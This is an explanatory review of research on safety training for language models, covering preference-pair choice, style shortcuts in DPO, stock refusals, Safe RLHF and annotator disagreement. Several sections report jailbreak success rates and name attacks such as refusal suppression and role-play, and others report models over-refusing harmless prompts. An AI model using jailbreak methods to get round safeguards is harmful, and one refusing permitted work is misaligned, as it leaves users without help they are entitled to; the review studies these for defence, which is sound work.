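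For one set, the model under test wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. For two others, the reward model picked in the same way from a pool of responses, written either by all six models or by those six plus GPT-4o and four larger open models. Three more sets used no reward model. Their rejected response was always the tested model's own, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset, where human annotators had preferred it. The last set was the original human-labelled pairs.

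The researchers then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that scored 5.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses, ranked | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
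| Pool of eleven models, ranked | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Pool of six models, ranked | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Human-chosen over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

Every model was safest after training on its own ranked responses. Training on the pools gave the next-safest models, and training on the unranked combinations gave much worse results. Wang and colleagues emphasise the poor results from stronger models' responses, but human-chosen responses did just as badly. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the choice of pairs changed average scores by at most two percentage points.

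In the unranked sets, the label records only who wrote each response, so these sets don't cleanly test the effect of correct labels. If the model refused a request and the human-chosen response was harmful, training on the pair taught the model to prefer the harmful response. This could happen often, since an AI judge in the study by Kumar and colleagues rated 82% of chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. This explanation is less likely for the GPT-4o pairs, because GPT-4o usually refuses such requests. The fairest comparison is between the three sets that a reward model ranked. In these sets, a model's own responses have a smaller advantage, at 14% against 22% and 28% for the other two.

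Wang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they describe no jailbreak method and AdvBench requests are plainly worded, so the figures measure how often a model gives harmful answers to plain requests. With 100 requests, a result of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points. The gap between 14% and 54% is therefore far too large to be chance, though the gap between 1% and 4% could be.

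The ranking in the table also depends on how responses are judged. When the researchers counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, the average success rate was 54% for models trained on their own responses and 36% for the pool of eleven. Phrase counting is a poor measure here, since it put the success rate against one Mistral model at 90%, compared with 4% when GPT-4o was the judge. But without it, the ranking depends on a single AI judge.

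### Learning style instead of safety

Wang and colleagues attribute the results to a shortcut. When GPT-4o writes the chosen responses and the model being trained writes the rejected ones, the model can rank every pair correctly by recognising GPT-4o's style, without distinguishing harmful responses from safe ones. With these pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. It fell slowly when the model wrote both responses.

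A simplified version of the loss shows why this would stop the model from learning about safety. Suppose that the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses has a part $s$ that comes from safety and a part $t$ that comes from style. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(s+t)$, and the push it gives to either part is

$$\sigma\big(-(s+t)\big).$$

At the start, both parts are zero and the push is 0.5. If the model quickly learns the style and $t$ reaches 6, the push falls to 0.0025 and $s$ barely grows after that. When the model later receives a harmful request, it could write a refusal or a harmful answer in the same style. The style part is then equal for both, so only the small safety part favours the refusal.

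The researchers tested how easy the pairs were to tell apart by training a simple linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped when the pairs were ranked from the model's own responses. Across all the models and datasets, harmful answers were most common when the pairs were easiest to separate and least common when they were moderately hard to separate. Safety was somewhat worse when the two responses were nearly indistinguishable, probably because the pair contained too little information. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* reports the same problem in its 2025 experiments. Both responses came from one safety-trained model, and the chosen and rejected reasoning followed the safety policies about equally well.

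The researchers tried to find the cue by removing likely candidates from the pairs that placed human-chosen responses over the model's own. The rate of harmful answers was 51% with the original pairs, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after cleaning up formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses. None of these changes lowered the rate by more than two points, so the cue is still unknown. The link between separability and safety is also only a correlation, because changing who writes the responses changes their content as well as their style.

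Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a style feature reveals. They consider datasets in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, a classifier that sees only this feature can pick the chosen response with accuracy

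$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, and a feature appears in 90% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones. Picking the response with the feature, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the chosen response 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this accuracy. If one model writes both responses, the feature is equally common in each before ranking, and it helps predict the choice only if responses with it tend to be ranked higher. If a pool of models writes the responses, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so its habits partly cancel out.

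In their data, a classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and headings, scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another on maths problems, where chance is 50%. Training on responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on general benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on datasets with two fixed writers produced no gain on average. Datasets with nine writers and no judge gave better results than those with two writers for three of the four models tested, but did not match the judged data.

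Curci and colleagues did not test safety, but their results cast doubt on the claim by Wang and colleagues that the problem is specific to safety. The disagreement may come from their different benchmarks. Wang's general tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, where DPO has little effect on scores whatever data it uses. Curci's tests included following instructions and solving problems.

Findings also conflict on how much the rejected responses matter. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of chosen responses drives general performance and that rejected ones matter less. In the safety experiment, the chosen responses in the original pairs and the "human-chosen over own" pairs came from the same source, yet the average rate of harmful answers was 26% with the original rejected responses and 57% with the model's own. Either rejected responses matter more for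 safety than for general performance, or replacing them with the model's own made many of the labels wrong.

### Selected pairs and larger datasets

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested DPO against jailbreaks, comparing the full PKU-SafeRLHF training set with a filtered subset in which every pair had one safe and one unsafe response. The table shows the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 1.5B under refusal suppression, an attack that discourages the model from declining. Before DPO, the rate was 34.9%.

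| Training pairs | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

More data helped in both cases, but 2,000 filtered pairs helped about as much as 40,000 original ones. The full dataset includes the filtered pairs, so adding the other 57,688 made the model less resistant, even though it trained for more steps. The extra pairs may do harm beyond diluting the useful ones, since many of them rank one unsafe response above another.

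These results are more convincing than those from AdvBench because the judge was better. Guan and colleagues checked it against a human reviewer on 624 responses, and the two agreed on 98.6%. However, they trained most of the models only once. They also used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the model might do better.

Some of the small model's gain came from refusing more prompts in general. After training on the filtered pairs, it refused 69% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 48%. Llama 3.1 8B did not have this problem. With the filtered pairs, its over-refusal fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%, and its attack success rate fell to zero under both refusal suppression and a role-play attack. With all 63,094 original pairs, the attack success rates were 12.5% for refusal suppression and 2.9% for role-play.

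### How harmless training can undo safety

A developer may later adapt a safe model to another task. To test how much resistance to jailbreaks would remain, Guan and colleagues trained their models further on 20,000 harmless instruction-following examples. The table gives the role-play attack's success rates before and after this extra training.

| Model | Without DPO | With DPO on filtered pairs |
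|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.3% → 84.9% | 1.3% → 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% → 39.3% | 0.0% → 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.3% → 96.2% | 6.7% → 86.9% |

The largest model lost nearly all its resistance, while Llama kept most of it. Models without DPO also became easier to jailbreak, so the damage is not unique to preference training. Testing only with plain harmful requests would have missed almost all of the damage, because the 14-billion-parameter model with DPO gave harmful answers to just 1.0% of them, up from 0.3%.

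Safety is easy to lose, possibly because it depends on very little of the response. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes a response's first few tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If an attack or further training changes those tokens, the model may write the rest as if it had never had safety training. Later work took up the goal in their paper's title, *Safety alignment should be made more than just a few tokens deep*.

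*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from its own responses, with a copy of itself as the teacher. The method helped most clearly against attacks that interfere with the opening of the response. Results for human-written jailbreaks were mixed. On Qwen3 8B, the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded fell from 90.6% to 61.6%, but average attack success rose on two models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

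Restoring lost safety may take few examples. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that became less safe after training on harmless reasoning tasks. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to that training kept a 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate low, although about 37% of its safe responses still contained attempts to justify the request in their reasoning.

### The wording of refusals

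Safety datasets often begin every refusal with nearly the same sentence. In Curci's formula, such a sentence is a feature that appears in almost all the chosen responses and few of the rejected ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how stock refusals affect a model. They used no preference pairs, only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. They trained on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the wording of the safety responses.

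The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless prompts come from XSTest. The last column shows the average result across four collections of harmful prompts, some of them with jailbreaks.

| Safety responses in the training data | Harmless prompts answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreak-style prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 21% |
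| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 25% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 20% |

Removing the stock sentence greatly reduced over-refusal and left resistance to jailbreaks about the same. On another set of plain harmful requests, the model trained on reasons alone complied slightly more often, with 6% instead of 2%. Reasons that named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than general ones and raised the share of harmless prompts that the model answered to 80%.

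The sentence's position and repetition both mattered. Moving it to the end of the response raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 60%, and replacing it with 15 different phrasings raised the share to 55%. Even with a fixed, friendly opening that didn't mention refusing, the share was only 44%, compared with 71% for reasons alone.

Kim and Kim also tested a shortcut directly, which the experiments on style in preference pairs did not do. They added the stock refusal only to training responses whose prompt contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as those about photography, compared with 88% to 90% when the refusal was tied to other words. The model had learned to associate the word itself with refusing. This is evidence that repeated wording causes over-refusal, but there is no sign in the jailbreak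 results that it also makes models easier to attack.

### Adversarial prompts and label accuracy

These experiments show that training on correct responses to plain requests sometimes gives little protection against adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that training on plain prompts alone only slightly improved resistance to adversarial ones. Training on adversarial prompts alone had the opposite weakness, and leaving out harmless examples made models refuse harmless requests too often. None of the experiments varied both label accuracy and the share of adversarial prompts, so they don't show which matters more in general.

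Newer models show a similar gap. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained reasoning models on 5,000 examples without any jailbreaks, half of them harmful requests and half sensitive but harmless ones. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the rate of unsafe or borderline responses stayed at 83% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and fell from 82% to 74% for Qwen3 4B. Training instead on 72,000 trick questions, less than 1% of them related to safety, lowered the rates to 72% and 64% respectively. The models may have failed more from not checking what a request really asks for than from not recognising harm. But the researchers also used a different training method for the trick questions, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

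Guan and colleagues found evidence of the opposite. They describe no jailbreaks in their training data, yet DPO on well-chosen pairs stopped two kinds of jailbreak almost completely. This may be because DPO also shows the model what to avoid, or because two fixed attacks are an easier test than a large and varied collection of attacks.

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the prompts from that of the responses. They had an AI attacker rewrite 1,000 harmful requests until the rewritten versions jailbroke a large model. That model then explained the harmful request behind each prompt, how the wording disguised it and why to refuse. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the prompts and explanations and tested it on four collections of harmful requests.

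The average attack success rate fell from 66.7% to 6.7%. With plain prompts and the same kind of explanation, it was about 14 points higher. With adversarial prompts and bare refusals, it was 62.6%, barely better than no training. In this experiment, the content of the responses mattered more than whether the prompts were disguised, even though the bare refusals were also correct. Bare refusals can be more effective, though. An older method that trains on plain requests with a fixed refusal had an attack success rate of 27.4% in the same tests.

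The comparison also limits the case for training a model on its own responses. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proposes that a model should write its own safety examples, because a larger model's responses may be too unlike its own. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time against a model trained this way, compared with 6.7% for one trained on explanations from the much larger model. The prompts also differed, but training on another model's responses clearly need not be harmful. Here the model only learned to imitate those responses. It had no rejected responses to compare them with, so it could not succeed just by telling two writers apart. However, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the trained model's safety did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or ability.

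Another approach trains the model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it does to the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes using the model's own response to the plain request as the training target when a jailbreak surrounds that request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the idea with only 100 harmful prompts. No annotator has to judge the disguised version, which avoids most annotators missing the same harm. But the method only extends refusals that the model already gives, so any errors in how it handles plain requests carry over.

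Training on known attacks may not stop new ones. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that every role-play attack failed against Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained to resist them, while other kinds still worked. Safety training now covers more attacks. *ReSI* (2026) reports that training four models against generated attacks cut the success rate of one unfamiliar kind from 72–100% to 0–18%. Another, which works over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 17–43% of cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak resistance, credits recent gains mainly to better data curation, several stages of safety training and deliberate attack testing, but it measured attack success rates of up to 63% on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B.

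## Does it help to label helpfulness and harm separately?

Separate labels probably help, but nobody has shown that they make a chatbot harder to jailbreak. In two published comparisons, chatbots trained on separate labels generally gave less harmful responses than those trained on one overall label. Both comparisons changed the training method along with the labels, and neither used a standard set of jailbreaks.

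### Two rankings and a safety mark

Annotators who label helpfulness and harm separately first mark each response as safe or unsafe on its own. They then compare two responses to the same prompt and choose which is more helpful and which is more harmful. They are instructed to make these two choices independently, so a clear and complete answer to a dangerous request should count as both more helpful and more harmful.

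Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and warns of the legal risks. Response B answers the question more fully and has a better structure. The researchers would expect these labels:

| Question for the annotator | Label |
|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | B |
| Which response is more harmful? | B |
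| Is A safe? | Safe |
| Is B safe? | Unsafe |

With a single label, the annotator would have to weigh helpfulness against harm and record only which response they preferred. A label favouring A would omit that B answered the question better, and a label favouring B would omit that B was dangerous. In both cases, the criterion that decided the choice would become hidden context.

The safety marks show whether each response is safe, which neither ranking does. If both responses gave instructions, the rankings could look the same as in the table, but both marks would be "unsafe". This matters in practice because the AI judge that Kumar and colleagues used rated most of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe.

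### Training with a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF, a version of RLHF that uses all of these labels. It trains two models to score responses. The reward model $R$ is trained on the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model $C$ is trained on the harm rankings and the safety marks, and gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

Write $y_+$ for the more harmful response in a pair and $y_-$ for the less harmful one. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a response marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe. The loss of the cost model is

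$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_+)-C(x,y_-)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_+\,C(x,y_+)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_-\,C(x,y_-)\big)\big].$$

The first term depends only on the gap between the two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would not change it. The other two terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe by pushing the costs of unsafe responses above it and those of safe responses below it. In effect, they compare each response with an imaginary one whose cost is exactly zero. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, but one gives full instructions and the other only vague hints, the ranking gives the hints a lower cost while the safety labels keep both costs positive, so the cost model doesn't learn that the hints are harmless.

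Training then looks for the most helpful chatbot whose average cost stays within a limit $\ell$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \ell.$$

The averages are over training prompts and the chatbot's own responses. To solve this problem, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the multiplier:

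$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \ell\big)\Big].$$

As in ordinary RLHF, a further penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts against a response, because training favours responses with a high value of $R - \lambda C$. Suppose harmful instructions have a reward of 4 and a cost of 5, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the instructions score 3.5 and the refusal 1.4, so training favours the instructions. With $\lambda$ at 1, the instructions score −1 and the refusal 5. Training favours the refusal whenever $\lambda$ is above one third.

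Nobody has to find the right price in advance. During training, the algorithm repeatedly multiplies $\lambda$ by

$$e^{\,\alpha\lambda(\bar C - \ell)},$$

where $\bar C$ is the recent average cost and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. In the later rounds of the experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.04. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, the price rises by about 8% at each update, until harmful answers no longer pay. If the average cost is 2 below the limit, the price falls by about 8%, and training puts more weight on helpfulness again.

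### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that followed instructions but readily gave harmful answers. They ran three rounds of training, each with new responses, labels, and reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses.

On the team's own evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. When people compared responses, the final model's Elo ratings were 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, these gains imply that it would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

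These gains were large for 2023, but they came from the labels, the added prompts and the training method together. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the team's attacks, which made the test harder than a list of plain requests, but it did not measure resistance to established jailbreak methods.

One experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the labels by keeping the responses the same. Annotators gave a single overall preference between responses from the first round, and the researchers then applied ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. However, switching to ordinary RLHF also removed the safety marks, the cost model and the adjustable multiplier.

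Another of their experiments suggests that separate labels alone don't produce the full gain, and that the multiplier accounts for part of it. The researchers kept the separate reward and cost models but combined the two scores with a fixed weight, trying seven values between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged the responses in both experiments.

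Separate labels for helpfulness and safety were more consistent than labels for overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% of overall preferences. Researchers who checked samples of the work approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

But asking about helpfulness and harm separately does not guarantee better agreement. For the larger version of *BeaverTails*, which used the same two-stage scheme, annotators agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of harmlessness rankings. These rates are close to the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues found for a single label. Agreement on the safe and unsafe marks was much higher, at 81.68%, so they may be the most dependable part of the scheme.

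### PKU-SafeRLHF

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset that grew out of this work, with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 prompt-response items with safety marks and 166,800 preference pairs. The pairs have separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a single overall preference, so researchers can compare the two kinds of label.

Annotators check each response against 19 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, cybercrime and animal abuse. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A refusal therefore counts as safe, however harmful the request. Some categories overlap. For example, the correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55.

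Unsafe responses also get a severity level:

| Level | Typical harm | Response needed | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight, short-term harm to individuals | Simple personal measures | 13.5% |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals or limited harm to groups, often illegal | Government or professional help | 72.5% |
| Severe | Widespread, lasting harm to groups | National or international resources | 14% |

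With only safe and unsafe labels, an insult and a plan for mass violence can get the same label. Severity levels let a developer give the plan more weight. Ji and colleagues used severity levels to train a filter for conversations, which identified severity with 85% accuracy but caught only 47% of the minor cases. The cost model in their chatbot experiments used only the safe and unsafe labels, so those experiments do not show whether severity levels improve a chatbot's own behaviour.

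GPT-4 suggested a label and explained its reasoning before a human annotator chose the final label. GPT-4 also made the first quality check, on 20% of each batch, and then human inspectors and the researchers checked smaller samples. Annotators agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time and with the researchers 83.8% of the time, while GPT-4 and the researchers agreed 86.2% of the time. Seeing GPT-4's suggestions before deciding may have raised the annotators' agreement with it.

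High agreement also does not settle where the line between safe and unsafe should be. Suleymanov and colleagues found that some PKU-SafeRLHF labels changed under a stricter policy. Many of the relabelled responses gave factual information in a neutral tone. The original annotators had accepted them, but under the stricter policy the information counted as help with causing harm.

Ji and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference by training three versions of Alpaca, based on successive generations of the Llama model. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting version.

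| Starting model | Overall label, helpfulness | Overall label, harmlessness | Separate labels, helpfulness | Separate labels, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on separate labels had higher win rates in every comparison, although the difference in harmlessness for Alpaca 1 was negligible. But they received Safe RLHF, while the models with overall labels received ordinary RLHF, so this experiment has the same weakness as the one from 2023.

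The dataset seems to have mattered more than the number of labels. When the researchers applied Safe RLHF to the separate labels in BeaverTails, harmlessness win rates were between 63.8% and 83.7%. All three models did better with a single overall label from PKU-SafeRLHF. However, PKU-SafeRLHF is newer and also has more varied prompts and clearer responses, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

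### Separate safety models in industry

Large developers adopted separate reward models early. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports training one for helpfulness and another for safety, drawing on more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own. Each model was also trained on some data labelled for the other criterion. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness data and an equal amount of other data, some of it labelled for safety. Helpfulness comparisons made up about 10% of the safety model's data.

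DeepSeek went further by using different kinds of labels for helpfulness and safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and its safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each marked safe or unsafe. Because the safety responses were not ranked, annotators never had to choose the better of two harmful answers. The company also assigned each general query to either the safety or the helpfulness dataset, which could leave a gap if a disguised harmful request ends up in the helpfulness dataset.

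Pairwise safety labels remain in use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model, trained on experts' comparisons of responses to adversarial prompts, and a separate helpfulness model.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method that penalises unsafe responses in proportion to how harmful they are and rewards helpfulness within the safety limits. A chatbot can earn a reward for giving general information or a safer alternative, whereas older training rewarded only refusal. OpenAI found that GPT-5, trained with this method, gave fewer unsafe answers than the earlier model o3 to requests with both harmless and harmful uses. GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe, and its responses were more helpful. Many other things changed between the two models, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of severity scores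 alone.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

No published experiment appears to have compared overall labels with separate ones on the same prompts and responses, using the same training method, and measured both jailbreaks and over-refusal. PKU-SafeRLHF has both kinds of label for the same pairs of responses. A researcher could train one reward model on the overall labels and two on the separate ones, combine the two models' scores with a fixed weight, and then train a chatbot on each reward with the same RLHF procedure.

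The closest jailbreak results compare two methods that both treat safety separately. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 prompt-response items, each marked safe or unsafe, and its adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies when average cost exceeds the limit. On 120 jailbreak prompts kept out of training, the Safe RLHF chatbot gave 98 unsafe responses and the new chatbot 14.

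If those figures are right, a chatbot trained with separate labels can still be very easy to jailbreak. But the researchers judged the answers with their own classifier, which had also guided their chatbot's training, so the test favoured their method. Some of the prompts may not have been jailbreaks, since the example in the paper's main text asks directly how to launder money through a business.

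Human reviewers found a much smaller difference on XSTest. They judged that the Safe RLHF chatbot responded appropriately to 221 of the 250 harmless prompts and 179 of the 200 harmful ones. For the new chatbot, the figures were 225 and 191. Since both chatbots responded appropriately to most of the harmless prompts, neither had achieved its safety by refusing nearly everything.

The Safe RLHF cost model did much worse than the chatbot. It accepted only 18 of the same chatbot's responses to the harmless prompts. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors partly to keywords. In one case, the cost model rated a response unsafe even though the response only told a novelist's character to call a locksmith or wait. The result is hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data for a cost model trained on all three rounds. The model may work poorly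 on prompts unlike those in its training set.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the rankings. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but have only five safety marks, so the comparisons might outweigh the marks and push a safe response's cost above zero. Dai and colleagues' published loss avoids this problem because it counts both responses' marks again in every pair. Suppose the safe response with the highest cost has a cost above zero. In each pair that includes it, its mark pushes the cost down with a strength of more than 0.5, while the comparison can push it up with at most 0.5. A model flexible enough to score every response freely would therefore bring the cost below zero. Real cost models are less flexible, so errors like those on XSTest remain possible.

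There is better evidence that safety labels can help against jailbreaks when developers use them to select training data. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, a small model resisted a jailbreak far better after training only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response than after training on all of PKU-SafeRLHF. If a dataset recorded only overall preferences, developers would have to label its responses for safety before they could select such pairs.

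### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so very safe responses can make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a chatbot gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

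This weakness could matter for jailbreaks. If disguised requests are a small part of the training prompts, harmful answers to them barely change the average and so do little to raise the multiplier. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be safe, but they limited the average instead because it is hard to guarantee the safety of every possible response with reinforcement learning. They lowered the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two, which leaves less room for harmful answers but does not rule them out.

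Peng and colleagues propose replacing the average cost in the penalty with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(x,y),\,0\}\big].$$

A response with a cost of −10 now contributes zero, so it can't cancel one with a cost of 5. The researchers tested both penalties on a chatbot whose average cost was already within the limit but which gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the prompts. Limiting the average cost didn't make the chatbot any safer, but the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses. Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty still uses the average, so it doesn't solve this problem.

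The limit is also hard to choose. The safety marks justify zero as a boundary for a single response, but the labels don't show that an average of −3 is safe enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished chatbot meets the limit, and proposes a method that meets it with a chosen probability. Any such guarantee still depends on how accurate the cost model is.

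Some newer methods let developers change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that trades off reward against cost while the chatbot writes, without changing its parameters. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combines them later. That method refused fewer harmless factual questions than the RLHF methods it was compared with. Developers can test several settings on jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but they still have to decide how many failures of each kind to accept.

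### Extra work for annotators and developers

Dai and colleagues learned in early discussions with their labelling team that annotators can find it unnatural to call a dangerous answer helpful. In response, they wrote two guides with examples and gave about 200 candidates a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers, keeping 70 of them.

One published pair from PKU-SafeRLHF shows how hard it is to separate helpfulness from harm. A user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests consulting a lawyer. Annotators marked the second as both safer and more helpful. They may have thought that legal advice served the user better. But the guidelines define helpfulness by accuracy, information and following instructions, so concern about harm may also have influenced the helpfulness label.

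Separate labelling also costs more, because annotators give two rankings and two safety marks instead of one judgement. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the financial costs are substantial, and their method also trains an extra scoring model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler alternatives, including SafeDPO, which handles safety in a single stage of DPO-style training. These methods reduce the computing but not the human work. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators received suggestions from GPT-4, with an analysis to check before making their own decision, which was meant to reduce that work.

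## Why do annotators disagree about safety, and what makes their labels more reliable?

Annotators disagree about safety mainly because they have no real opinion, form one on the spot, read the instructions differently or hold different values. Careless work also adds errors. Each cause needs its own remedy, and several are cheap, but none of the studies below tested whether these remedies make a chatbot harder to jailbreak.

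### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a user asks how to keep track of a partner's messages, and the chatbot explains how to check which devices are logged in to an account. Four annotators must mark the response safe or unsafe. The first doesn't know whether the advice could help someone spy, and guesses. The second marks it unsafe if the user writes "spy on" but safe if the user writes "keep an eye on". The third thinks the task is to judge the user's request, not the response. The fourth understands the task but believes partners have no right to keep secrets from each other.

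*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses sixty years of survey research to explain the first two cases. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Answers without an opinion behind them are called non-attitudes. Opinions that people form while answering are called constructed preferences, and they still carry some information. Someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. Constructed preferences become a problem when wording or order decides the answer.

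A single label doesn't show why the annotator chose it. Asking the same question twice can expose guessing, and rewording it can expose sensitivity to phrasing. Neither test catches an annotator who always misreads the instructions the same way, because their answers will be consistent.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses out of 100. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had scored responses to two nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other cases, the person may have had a good reason to change the score.

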